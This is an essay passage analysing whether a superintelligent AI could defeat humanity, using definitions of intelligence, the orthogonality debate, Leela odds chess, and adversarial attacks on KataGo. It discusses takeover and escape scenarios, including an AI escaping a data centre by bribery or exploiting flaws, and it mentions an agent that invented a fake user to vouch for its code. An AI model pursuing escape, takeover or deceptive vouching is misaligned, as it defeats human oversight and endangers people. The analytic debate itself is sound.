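If you think you have found one, then $\pi_1$ has a flaw you missed, $\pi_0$ is better than it looks, or you were wrong to expect the agent to choose $\pi_0$.

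This rules out corporations, which people sometimes call superintelligent. Arbital denies that they are, because they are not instrumentally efficient. When a company corrects a well-known mistake, for example by sacking its chief executive, its share price often jumps at once, so plenty of outsiders had seen a better plan for years.

One commenter on the Arbital entry tried to show that efficiency follows from being better than humans at everything. The commenter argued that predicting an error in the system's estimate is itself a task, so if a human could do it, the system could do it better and would correct the error. This argument works fairly well for estimates. It is weaker for plans, because the system has to examine the point where it has gone wrong, and searching for better plans takes time.

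Another commenter complained that hardly any argument about AI risk needs a property as strong as efficiency, since the danger doesn't suddenly become a different kind of danger when a system becomes smarter than people in every way. Someone replying on the page conceded that efficiency is "often overpowered as an assumption for the conclusion being offered".

Some people in AI safety now use the term "overwhelming superintelligence" for a system so much smarter than all of humanity put together that it could out-strategise everyone. They wanted a separate term because others had started using "superintelligence" for systems that beat most people at some tasks and fail at others. They also distinguish an overwhelming superintelligence from a moderate one, which might be smarter than any individual but not much of a threat on its own.

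Whether a system overwhelms people depends on the people as well as the system. A fairly modest AI could overwhelm a world that used only a fraction of its strength, while a much more intelligent one might fail if people had prepared. The term "overwhelming superintelligence" therefore comes close to naming the conclusion. MIRI's definition has a similar problem because it includes military capacities. Defining a word this way is legitimate, but "an overwhelming superintelligence would overwhelm us" doesn't establish whether people can build one.

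### Was Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived?

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls giving someone the achievement definition, that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that by this definition "Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived", and that he had in effect defined intelligence as power.

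A cognitive definition avoids this result, but under it intelligence no longer implies power. Patel observes that "the physicists are not running the world" and suspects that extreme power may be less closely correlated with abstract reasoning than with height. He thinks power comes mostly from authority and trust.

The economist Robin Hanson had raised much the same objection 18 years earlier, in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Yudkowsky wanted to measure how well an agent steers the world towards what it prefers. Take all the possible outcomes and find the fraction $p$ that the agent would like at least as much as the one that happened. Its optimisation power, in bits, is

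$$\log_2 \frac{1}{p}$$

An agent that gets one of the best 1,024 outcomes out of 1,048,576 has hit a target of one in 1,024, which is 10 bits. Each further bit halves the size of the target. Yudkowsky then defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", roughly the ability to hit small targets in many different areas without using too many resources.

Hanson asked how this differed from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely things. Another reader imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The idiot can now achieve things that Einstein can't, but hardly anyone would call the idiot more intelligent.

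The natural reply is to compare intelligence with resources held equal. In a follow-up, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky (2008) gives the example of natural selection, which has designed eyes, wings and brains. It took 3.85 billion years and about $10^{44}$ experiments, and human engineers with the same time and number of experiments would produce far better designs. Natural selection is therefore much less intelligent than people, despite its achievements. By the same reasoning, we should judge Stalin by how other people would have done with his party and his secret police. The Legg–Hutter formula already includes this comparison.

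Intelligence is hard to measure this way. Yudkowsky first suggested dividing optimisation power by the resources used, but Hanson objected that this makes little sense. Suppose one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratio is the same, but the second mind has hit a target about a trillion times smaller with twice the computation, and is probably much better designed. Yudkowsky admitted that the division was "handwaving". He settled for ranking one mind as more intelligent than another if it does better with the same resources, which leaves some pairs of minds unranked.

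Comparing agents with equal resources doesn't fully answer the Stalin example. He was a cobbler's son who started without a secret police, and acquiring one was part of what he achieved. But a single career involves a lot of luck, and the definition concerns what an agent can expect to achieve across many different situations. Stalin's talent for party intrigue might not have got him far in physics. Most physicists have never tried to run the world, so their failure to do so shows little about their ability to reach their goals. Patel's example is a good objection to inferring intelligence from success, but it doesn't refute the achievement definition if people apply it carefully.

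Someone who answers Patel by holding resources equal can't then conclude from the definition alone that the system would win. On that definition, "more intelligent than humanity" means that the system would do better than humanity from the same position, but in a conflict the two would not start from the same position. A brilliant investor would do better than a dim heir if they had equal money, but if the investor has £1,000 and the heir has £1 billion, the heir will outbid the investor for a house they both want.

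The line between intelligence and resources is also unclear. The village idiot was told the password, but a system that worked it out would have got the same advantage by thinking. One commenter on Patel's essay replied that an AI could combine a great physicist's understanding with Trump's feel for people, and run thousands of copies that cooperate towards the same ends. It is unclear whether the extra copies count as more intelligence or more resources. Genewein and colleagues would count millions of copies as one system, but copies need computers, which somebody has to pay for and could switch off. The choice of label doesn't change the outcome, but it does affect the argument from the definition, because counting more things as intelligence rather than resources makes step 5 easier to reach and step 2 harder to satisfy.

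Comparisons between people may not tell us much about AI, because people are so alike. Yudkowsky notes that all the data on what IQ is worth in the market come from differences within one species. "How much would you pay a chimpanzee to run your hedge fund?" he asks. This is a fair reason not to extrapolate from Stalin and the physicists, but it is just as much a reason not to assume that the gap between people and a more intelligent system will matter as much as the one between chimpanzees and people.

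### The theory of betterness

Hanson later turned his complaint into a parody, *The Betterness Explosion* (2011), in which somebody discovers a grand theory of betterness. This person uses the theory to become healthier, richer, sexier and better organised, and also to improve the theory itself. After a few rounds, they are so much better that they start a better business, win office or raise a better army, and soon rule the world. Hanson's mock conclusion is that it is obviously very important for the first person who discovers betterness to be nice.

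Hanson argues that people who fear an intelligence explosion use "intelligence" to mean little more than mental betterness. In his view, calling a person, a machine or a company intelligent means that it has many useful capabilities, not that it has a lot of one capability called intelligence. Making something broadly smarter therefore means improving a wide range of abilities, which usually can't be done quickly. He allows an exception for removing a handicap, as when a heavily drugged person gets better at almost everything once the drug wears off. He doesn't rule out a sudden leap, but he would want clearer signs that a powerful general theory exists before fearing such a leap.

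One reader objected that Hanson's comparison was unfair, because nobody can imagine a single mechanism that would improve cups of tea, cars and girlfriends, whereas many kinds of intelligent behaviour could conceivably share one. Developments since 2011 partly support this objection. Developers train large language models by broadly the same methods whatever their intended use, and the models have improved at mathematics, programming and translation together. This didn't require a grand theory of intelligence, so Hanson was too pessimistic if he thought broad improvement would need one.

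If "intelligence" means a set of abilities, those abilities can improve unevenly, as GPT-5.6 Sol's mix of successes and failures showed. A "far more intelligent" system could therefore be far better at every ability in the set, or only far better on average. Only the first guarantees that it is better at the abilities that win conflicts, and only if the set includes them. It isn't obvious which abilities those are, and a set that people chose by watching mathematicians and programmers might omit some.

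### Two meanings in one argument

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think the usual argument for AI risk switches between two meanings of "intelligence". Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct it like this:

- **Premise 1, the singularity claim:** people may well build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
- **Premise 2, the orthogonality thesis:** how intelligent a system is puts no limit on what it might want.
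- **Conclusion:** superintelligent AI is an existential risk, meaning that it could end the human species.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true if read charitably. But premise 1 is about general intelligence, the sort people have, only much more of it. Premise 2 is about instrumental intelligence, which finds good means to an end without questioning the end. An argument that changes the meaning of a word halfway through is invalid, even if every line is true. So they test whether a single meaning of "intelligence" could work in both premises.

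They think premise 2 is doubtful if both premises are about general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals and change them, sometimes for ethical reasons. A person brought up to count grains of sand could wonder whether this was a good way to spend a life. A mind that greatly exceeded ours in every area should be able to question its own goals in the same way.

Müller and Cannon think premise 1 is doubtful if both premises are about instrumental intelligence. Go programs such as AlphaGo find means to a given end far better than any person, but they threaten nobody because they consider only the board. To become dangerous, a Go program would have to consider facts outside the game, such as that it could win by bribing its opponent or that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who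 has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They ask why a program that can rethink its problem as broadly as a general does would not also question whether winning at Go matters.

They consider two ways to repair the argument. The first is to say that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing to reflect on. They reply that people who warn about AI haven't stated or defended this view, and that it would make extinction bad only according to one set of values among many. The second is to say that an AI might realise its goals are wrong and not care. They doubt that anyone can have moral insight without any motivation to act on it, and point out that with this repair the argument would no longer need the orthogonality thesis. They conclude that nobody has yet produced a sound argument for existential risk from superintelligence, though they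 accept that powerful instrumental AI could do very serious damage.

Häggström answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence, including the ability to reflect, that wouldn't serve some goal. A superintelligent paperclip maker could ask whether it should protect ecosystems instead. But its only standard for comparing the two goals is how many paperclips each choice would lead to, and keeping the old goal nearly always leads to more.

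There are odd exceptions. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maker and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the paperclip maker refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it agrees, the captor will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips. The paperclip maker changes its goal because doing so will result in more paperclips.

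Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent Go player could consider whether killing everyone is bad, but its conclusion would depend on what "bad" means. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the claim that killing everyone is bad may be false. A more intelligent agent finds false claims harder to accept, such as the claim that the moon is made of green cheese.

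He concedes that the argument could fail, but only if there are objective moral facts, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any agent that discovers them must act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts it but can't rule it out, and he admits that part of his reply is circular because it assumes that an agent can have stable final goals. Even if the Tall Order held, people would be safe only if the moral facts favoured keeping them alive.

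Häggström's argument about goals is the stronger one. Understanding a moral argument is different from being moved by it, just as a con artist can understand exactly how much the victims will suffer and cheat them anyway. But who would win is a separate question, and the two sides hardly disagree about it. Müller and Cannon's premise 1 already includes the loss of human control. They accept that premise, and support it by saying that it is hard to control entities more intelligent than humans.

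Their point about stepping outside the game is relevant to the contest, though. A system can excel at the problem it is given and still fail to notice that it faces a different one. Some current agents do notice, such as the one that invented a second user to vouch for its code on GitHub. We need evidence of this kind to show that a system has the ability, because Häggström's definition only settles what to call it.

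### Chimpanzees and chemistry prizes

The argument may not need a definition of intelligence, as Yudkowsky and Soares contend in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to their book. They note that over the last thirty years humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and chimpanzees have won none. Something about human brains lets people build particle accelerators, invent farming and fight wars, which chimpanzees don't do. "Intelligence" is a label for that something, whatever it turns out to be. Its effects don't depend on whether people can define it, just as a forest fire burns people whether or not they understand the chemistry of combustion.

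Pointing to the difference between humans and chimpanzees is a good answer to people who dismiss the whole subject because nobody can define intelligence. Engineers can build a dangerous machine without a definition, and it would still be dangerous if a philosopher showed that it wasn't truly intelligent. But the comparison is a poor way to show that a superintelligence would win, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't use it for that. It leaves open how much of the difference comes from individual brains and how much from language, numbers and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge. It also leaves open which AI systems have more of the same thing. A program that proves better theorems than any person may still lack some of what put people in charge of the planet.

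They explicitly apply the label to capabilities, not to the inner processes that produce them. These capabilities include manipulating people and planning strategy as well as doing science. A machine that was superhuman at all of these would be a formidable opponent. But this is another achievement definition, so someone would still have to show that a given machine meets it.

### The dilemma

Anyone who argues that a system would defeat us because it is vastly more intelligent has to define "intelligent", and each definition leaves an important part of the argument unproved.

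Suppose intelligence is defined as achievement, measured by how well an agent succeeds from its actual position against everyone who opposes it. A system vastly more intelligent than humanity in this sense would probably win, since winning is a large part of what the word now means. But it is hard to show that a real system is intelligent in this sense. Excellence in mathematics and programming isn't enough to show this. Patel makes this point about current AI, which developers improve by training it on specific valuable tasks such as coding. He thinks getting better at those tasks is not very strongly correlated with gaining power.

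If a cognitive definition is used instead, intelligence is much easier to establish. Genewein and colleagues list recent AI achievements, including a proof that the equations of fluid flow, with an outside force acting, can break down in finite time, and the translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language into another in under two weeks. People can check a proof and run a program, so they can see that these are remarkable feats of reasoning without settling what intelligence is. But nobody was trying to stop the AI from finding the proof. Someone still has to show that reasoning this good would let a system defeat people who are trying to stop it, and how much of an advantage it would give.

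Showing that a system is intelligent by the second definition does not support a conclusion that depends on the first. For example, people might call a system vastly intelligent because it proves hundreds of theorems, then conclude that it would beat us because vastly intelligent things get what they want. Each step sounds reasonable alone, so it is easy to miss that "intelligent" has changed its meaning between them.

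The gap between the two meanings is much wider for some activities than for others. Genewein and colleagues' list also includes a system that found nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, of a kind that lets someone with limited access to a computer take it over, and drafted repairs for them. Skill at programming comes close to being the power to break into computers, but it is much further from the power to command an army or keep a coalition together. So the link between cognitive ability and victory has to be argued separately for each activity.

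### When the best plan still loses

Instrumental efficiency seems to resolve the dilemma, because if no human could ever improve on the system's plans, it is hard to see how humans could beat it.

Humans could still beat an efficient system if none of its available plans were likely to work. Imagine a system that is trying to escape from a guarded data centre and has three options: persuading a guard, which would work 3% of the time, exploiting a software flaw (5%), or bribing a contractor (1%). An efficient system would exploit the flaw. No human could have found it a better plan, but it would still fail 19 times out of 20. A less intelligent system that tried to bribe the contractor would be a fifth as likely to escape, so the efficient system has a real advantage but is still unlikely to succeed. Arbital's definition allows for this, since it compares plans "given the options the agent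 has available".

Even perfect foresight wouldn't guarantee victory. Arbital suggests thinking of a paperclip maximiser as a time machine that always produces whichever output leads to the most paperclips. If every output it could produce led to someone switching it off, it would produce the one that led to the most paperclips and still be switched off. Efficiency also can't guarantee victory to every agent that has it, because if two efficient agents want incompatible things, at least one of them won't get what it wants.

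If a human can spot a problem with a plan and think of a better plan that avoids it, an efficient system won't choose the worse one. Efficiency therefore rules out one common reason for optimism, which is that an AI would fail because it forgot something obvious, such as its need for electricity or the suspicion it would arouse by moving too early. A critic who grants efficiency has to argue that there was no good plan to find. This is hard to show, because the critic can examine only the plans that people have thought of, and the system may have others. Someone who expects the system to win still has to show that the best plan would work, not just that the system would find it.

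## When the stronger player wins, and when it does not

People who expect a superintelligence to find a winning plan usually can't say what the plan would be. They often defend their confidence with an analogy to chess, where a beginner who plays the world champion knows they will lose even though they can't predict the champion's moves.

### Knowing the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky calls this state of mind "Vingean uncertainty", after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge once tried to write something like the story of the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

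The reference entry *Vingean uncertainty* uses Deep Blue as an example. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play as well as it did by making those moves. So when IBM's programmers built a machine that played better than they did, they could no longer predict its exact moves. They still knew that it would steer towards a win. As a chess program gets stronger, people become more confident that it will win, even though they are less able to predict its next move.

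The entry then introduces a second player, "RandomBlue". Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to your probabilities. On any single turn, you give each move the same probability for both players, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and think you have a decent chance against RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move that looks terrible, you should suspect that it has seen something you missed, but if RandomBlue makes the same move, it has probably blundered. Your confidence in Deep Blue therefore comes from your beliefs about how it chooses moves, and doesn't depend on predicting which moves it will make.

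Chess players can put a number on this confidence with the rating system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is $D$ points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. For a gap of 400 points, this gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. For 800 points it gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. The weaker player in the second case can expect about one point from a hundred games.

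Predictions based on chess ratings deserve trust because the ratings summarise the results of earlier games played under the same rules, in which both sides started with the same sixteen pieces. An AI system that has never fought humanity has no rating for that contest, and its rating at chess or mathematics can't substitute for one.

A track record can also lead people to badly underestimate newer systems. MIRI points out that Go programs went within a year from never winning a match against the worst professionals to never losing one against the best. This is a good reason not to take comfort from the failures of past AI systems, but it doesn't show how well the next one would do in a different contest.

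### Games that leave little room for skill

Tic-tac-toe always ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake, and most adults can learn not to make one. After that, no opponent can beat them, however intelligent. *Vingean uncertainty* allows for this exception in very simple, closed domains, where people may already know the best possible play, so nothing can surprise them by playing better.

Yudkowsky accepts that a superintelligence couldn't win at tic-tac-toe on paper, but adds that in a real game it badly wanted to win, it might sabotage the other player. The grid limits the moves a player can make, but it doesn't stop them from interfering with their opponent.

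This reply works only for a system that can act outside the grid, and many can't. Yudkowsky (2015) himself makes this point about chess programs in *Cognitive uncontainability*. A novice can't imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but knows that it won't upset the board, because it only outputs moves. Modern AI agents can send email, write software and use websites, so the people running them have no such assurance. People can confine a system to a narrow set of actions, but the confinement may be flawed.

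Luck limits skill in a different way, because the better player's advantage shows reliably only over many rounds. Suppose the better player wins each round of a card game 55% of the time. A single round is then close to a coin toss, but the better player wins the majority of 101 rounds about 84% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 rounds more than 99.9% of the time. The same difference in skill is worth about 35 Elo points in a single round and nearly 300 in a match of 101. Any estimate of how big an advantage skill gives therefore has to specify how long the contest lasts.

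A conflict between AI and humanity could resemble a short match or a long one. If a system had to seize control in one attempt, without knowing how thousands of soldiers and officials would react, it could fail even with a brilliant plan. If it could collect many small advantages and survive its failures, luck would matter much less. People can try to keep the match short by shutting a system down after the first failure they catch, but this doesn't help with failures they miss.

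### Playing without a queen

In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel uses chess to argue for the opposite conclusion. He imagines an opponent a hundred times smarter than any human at everything humans do, but with only a king and pawns. Although he says he is not well practised at chess, he would expect to beat it easily by trading off pieces until it had nothing left. He thinks smaller handicaps would be enough in more complicated games. In the strategy game StarCraft, a great human player with a 30-second head start could probably beat a superintelligence consistently, because thinking a hundred times faster doesn't make its side of the game run a hundred times faster. A lone system facing humanity would be at a far greater disadvantage, like a player who starts with one drone on a map covered in enemy bases.

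Hoel is surely right about the king and pawns. But he cites no games to support the StarCraft estimate, and it is hard to guess how large a handicap superior play can overcome. In chess, there are now some measurements. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, plays far better than any human on even terms, and over the past few years its developers have built versions that start without a knight, a rook or a queen.

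An ordinary chess engine looks for the move that does best against the strongest replies. This is little help when it is a rook down, because every move then loses to the strongest replies. The handicap versions of the engine Leela look instead for moves that people answer badly. Lichess, the website where they play, says that Leela avoids exchanging pieces even when this makes its position objectively worse, and chooses pawn structures that humans have little experience with.

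The method works surprisingly well in fast games. *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) reports that a version playing without a knight won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes each plus 10 seconds a move. According to Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess, drew a match of very fast games against Leela without its queen, lost 14–2 when it played without a knight and lost 9.5–4.5 when it played without a rook. Nakamura had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference.

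Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (March 2026) reports on an even more lopsided contest, in which Leela gave up its queen and the human only a knight. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the bots on his home computers, had offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. Five grandmasters tried, and only Jeffery Xiong, whose official blitz rating is above 2,700, succeeded. Playing with three minutes for the game plus one second a move, he won 20 points to 14 after a losing first day. The next best score, by an international master, was 25 to 32. The games Leela lost took more than 70 moves on average, and Kaufman expects Leela's results to get noticeably worse with every extra minute on the clock.

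Slow games confirm that time matters. In November 2025, 19 players in Jerusalem faced Leela for prize money, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. Leela played quickly and handled up to a dozen games at once on one graphics card. Playing without a rook, it won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, scoring 22 points out of 31, or 0.71 per game. Under the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a rating gap of 155 points. The opponents had an average rating of 2,166, so Leela performed like a player rated 2,321. With the same handicap in three-minute games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, it had won 39, drawn 11 and lost 9, a performance of 2,909.

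Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates from these results that a slow match would be fair for a human rated about 2,400 if Leela gave up a rook, and about 2,600 if it gave up a knight. By the Elo formula, a 2,800-rated player would score about 0.91 points a game against Leela without its rook, and a 2,000-rated club player only about 0.09. The club player would do a little better in practice, because Leela often accepts early draws when the game is going badly. So an elite grandmaster who usually loses to Leela at rook odds in three-minute games would probably beat it in a slow game, where the extra time to think helps the human about as much as a large increase in rating.

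The people who beat Leela in Jerusalem simplified the position until their extra rook decided the game. Those who lost got drawn into complications and eventually overlooked something. Lichess scores a player's accuracy by comparing their moves with a strong engine's. Nobody won at rook odds with an accuracy below 97%, and some players lost with 90–92%. A player quoted in *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* said, "Playing Leela feels like playing chess while tired. I just keep blundering."

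Something similar happened in Go this July, when Shin Jin-seo, the world's top player, faced the program KataGo. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), humans can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms, so the organisers chose a handicap meant to give both sides roughly equal chances. Shin started each game with two extra stones, worth about 17 points, and had five hours to think. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and wasn't allowed to compute during Shin's turns. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, gives these terms and describes how Shin lost the first game but won the second. In the second, he chose an opening that settled a large part of the board early, so that KataGo would have less room to catch up.

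Shin won the third game too, by 11.5 points. *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), in Hong Kong's 信報, puts his chance of winning at the start of that game at 99%. That estimate presumably applies only if both sides play equally well from then on, since Shin had already lost one of the three games from the same two-stone start.

These results support Hoel's general point that a big enough disadvantage defeats any amount of skill, but they count against the idea that a small one is enough. A rook is a large advantage, and for decades people thought it obvious that a master with an extra rook would beat any machine. If expert players could be so wrong about a game they had studied all their lives, nobody should be very sure that humanity's head start would be enough in a contest that has never taken place. A system planning a takeover should be unsure too, because it would have nothing like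 the experience available to the developers of Leela's handicap bots, who have had plenty of chances to see what works in over a million games against people.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

Shin needed a handicap because he was trying to play good Go. In 2022 researchers beat KataGo without a handicap by playing bad moves that exploited its weaknesses.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program, the "adversary", solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, whereas Go programs normally learn by playing against themselves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could feed any position into that network but couldn't look inside it. They started the adversary against early,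 weak versions of KataGo and moved it on to stronger ones as it improved.

The researchers' first adversary got KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. The adversary could then win by passing too, because two passes in a row end the game. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until it was safe to do so, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games of the next test.

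The researchers then trained a new adversary against the repaired version of KataGo. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

This "cyclic" attack worked less often when KataGo searched for longer before each move. Researchers measure that search in "visits", roughly the number of positions KataGo examines per move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but it still lost 97% of its games against the attack. With ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it lost 72% of a 50-game sample.

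The adversary plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats those amateurs. Elo ratings can't represent this circle. Under the Elo formula, a 97% score against KataGo would put the adversary about 600 points above it, so the adversary should easily beat every human. Elo predictions assume that a single number can describe each player's strength. This is nearly true for ordinary players, but it can fail badly when one side has trained to exploit the other.

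People could use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the paper's authors and a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically any opponent. KataGo lost these games despite being far better at ordinary Go, because Pelrine knew about one weakness in its play.

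KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of its 50 games against one of the new versions. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against that version at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three more serious defences, and new attackers beat all of them. The first, already used in later versions of KataGo, was training on many more examples of cyclic positions. For the second, they put another version of KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo learned to resist them. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the weakness came from the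 kind KataGo used.

| Defence | Attack | Visits per move by the defender | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on known cyclic positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Training on known cyclic positions, May 2024 version | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, by a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
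| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, by the same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack was new. KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason, then could not recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. Most of the other successful attacks were variations on the ring. A human sees at once that they are the same trick, but KataGo had to learn each variation separately.

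The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that one attacker's success rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo examined sixteen times as many positions. Once an attack was known, defending against it was always easy, but Tseng and colleagues could not find a defence that worked against attacks KataGo had not yet encountered.

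A system can be far better than humans at a task and still make mistakes that a human would never make. KataGo isn't instrumentally efficient, in the previous section's sense, since an amateur can look at one of those rings and suggest a better move. It is harder to say whether a superintelligence would have similar blind spots. Tseng and colleagues argue that they should be easy to remove in Go, because there are few legal moves and the program trains entirely against an opponent. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. KataGo also can't learn during a match, whereas a person who had lost ten games to the same trick would become suspicious of it, and a general system presumably would too.

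Who could find the weakness in time matters even more. Many Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers knew, none of them had exploited it in this way. Finding the weakness took a machine search that practised against a frozen copy of the program. An AI company could do this with its own system, because it has the weights and can run as many copies as it likes. Outsiders facing a system that had escaped would have no such copy, and probably only one chance. The system might also learn of a known weakness and train itself out of it, which is relatively easy. So the KataGo results are a good argument for searching for weaknesses before release, but they offer much less hope to people who start looking after a conflict has begun.

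An AI could run the same kind of search on people. Leela's handicap bots already do something similar by choosing objectively poor moves that humans handle badly.

### Which game would it be?

The chess analogy makes the stronger player's victory look certain when both sides start from equal positions, but that is the least realistic version of the analogy. Humanity would begin with most of the resources, so the Elo formula can't be applied as if the two sides had an equal start.

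Chess at heavy odds fits the starting position better, but a player can count chess material, unlike resources in the world, and the pieces don't change sides. In shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, players can return captured pieces to the board as their own, so a small early success can grow into a large army. If Christiano is right that an AI could recruit human allies, a real conflict would be closer to shogi. One reader of Hoel's essay went further and suggested that an AI wouldn't need to capture anything, because people will voluntarily hand over more and more decisions to AI until they are helpless without it.

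The conflict might also be a game whose rules nobody fully knows. *What is Vinge's principle?* calls a domain "rich" if it has too many strategies for people to find the best ones, as in chess, or if people don't know enough about it to say which outcomes are impossible, as in geopolitics. Even war games and the negotiation game Diplomacy have rulebooks that limit what players can do. In a domain like geopolitics, a more intelligent player has more to discover, including moves its opponents haven't thought to guard against. But people also have less reason to be confident about who would win. The beginner facing the world champion could be confident about the result because of a long record of earlier games, and this conflict has no such record.

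A contest between such a system and humanity would most likely resemble a game in which the stronger player starts with a large handicap and neither side fully knows the rules. In that case, the chess results leave open how far behind the system would start and how much it could take from humanity before anyone noticed the contest.

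## What intelligence cannot do, and how much more of it is worth

A superintelligence would face some obstacles in any contest with humanity. For example, it could not send a signal faster than light, however intelligent it was. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that would apply even to a system far beyond human ability.

| Limit | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
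| Physics | Sending information faster than light, or erasing it without using energy | Computing far faster and more cheaply than today's machines do |
| Real time | Seeing how a slow process ends before it ends, unless a simulation is accurate enough to replace it | Running thousands of experiments at once, or finding an early sign of the result |
| Physical manipulation | Building anything imaginable, or building anything instantly and for free | Using machines, factories and people that already exist |
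| Ignorance | Certainty about things nobody has measured, or has measured only roughly | Good guesses from partial evidence, and collecting more of it |
| Computational complexity | Solving every case of certain problems exactly in a practical amount of time | Solving the cases that come up, or finding answers that are nearly as good |
| Logic | One method that can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop | Settling the question for particular programs |

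Most of these limits are far above what people or current computers can do. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. At that minimum, one watt could erase about 350 billion billion bits a second, and today's chips use thousands of times more energy for the same work. Light takes about a fifteenth of a second to travel halfway round the world, which would slow down a mind spread over several continents but wouldn't help anyone outthink it.

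Complexity limits also matter less in practice than one might expect. The time needed to play chess perfectly provably grows exponentially as the board gets larger, but Leela plays imperfectly and still beats grandmasters at fast chess after giving up a rook. Genewein and colleagues point out that complexity results often concern only the hardest cases, and that approximate methods can do well on the rest. Some supposed limits are only conjectures. One of these, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, says that solving a standard kind of logic puzzle takes exponentially longer as the puzzle grows, and AI systems have recently produced candidate refutations of it.

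Logic limits both sides of a conflict. No program can correctly decide, for every piece of software, whether it is harmless, which limits defenders. Nor can any program find every flaw, which limits attackers less because they may need only one.

Genewein and colleagues warn that their list doesn't settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. Nor does it settle whether one could defeat humanity. People face all six limits too, so a limit protects them only where it hinders the system more than it hinders them. Real time probably hinders the system more, because a system that thinks a hundred times faster than its opponents loses much of that advantage while it waits for a factory to be built, and its opponents can use that time to discover the factory.

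### Why better measurements buy so little foresight

Ignorance is the limit that matters most for planning, because in some systems small errors grow very quickly. Suppose a forecast starts with an error $e$, the error doubles at every step, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size $T$. The number of useful steps is then

$$n = \log_2 \frac{T}{e}$$

Measuring the starting point 1,000 times more finely extends the forecast by about ten steps ($\log_2 1000$), whether it was originally good for five steps or fifty. A millionfold improvement adds only about twenty steps.

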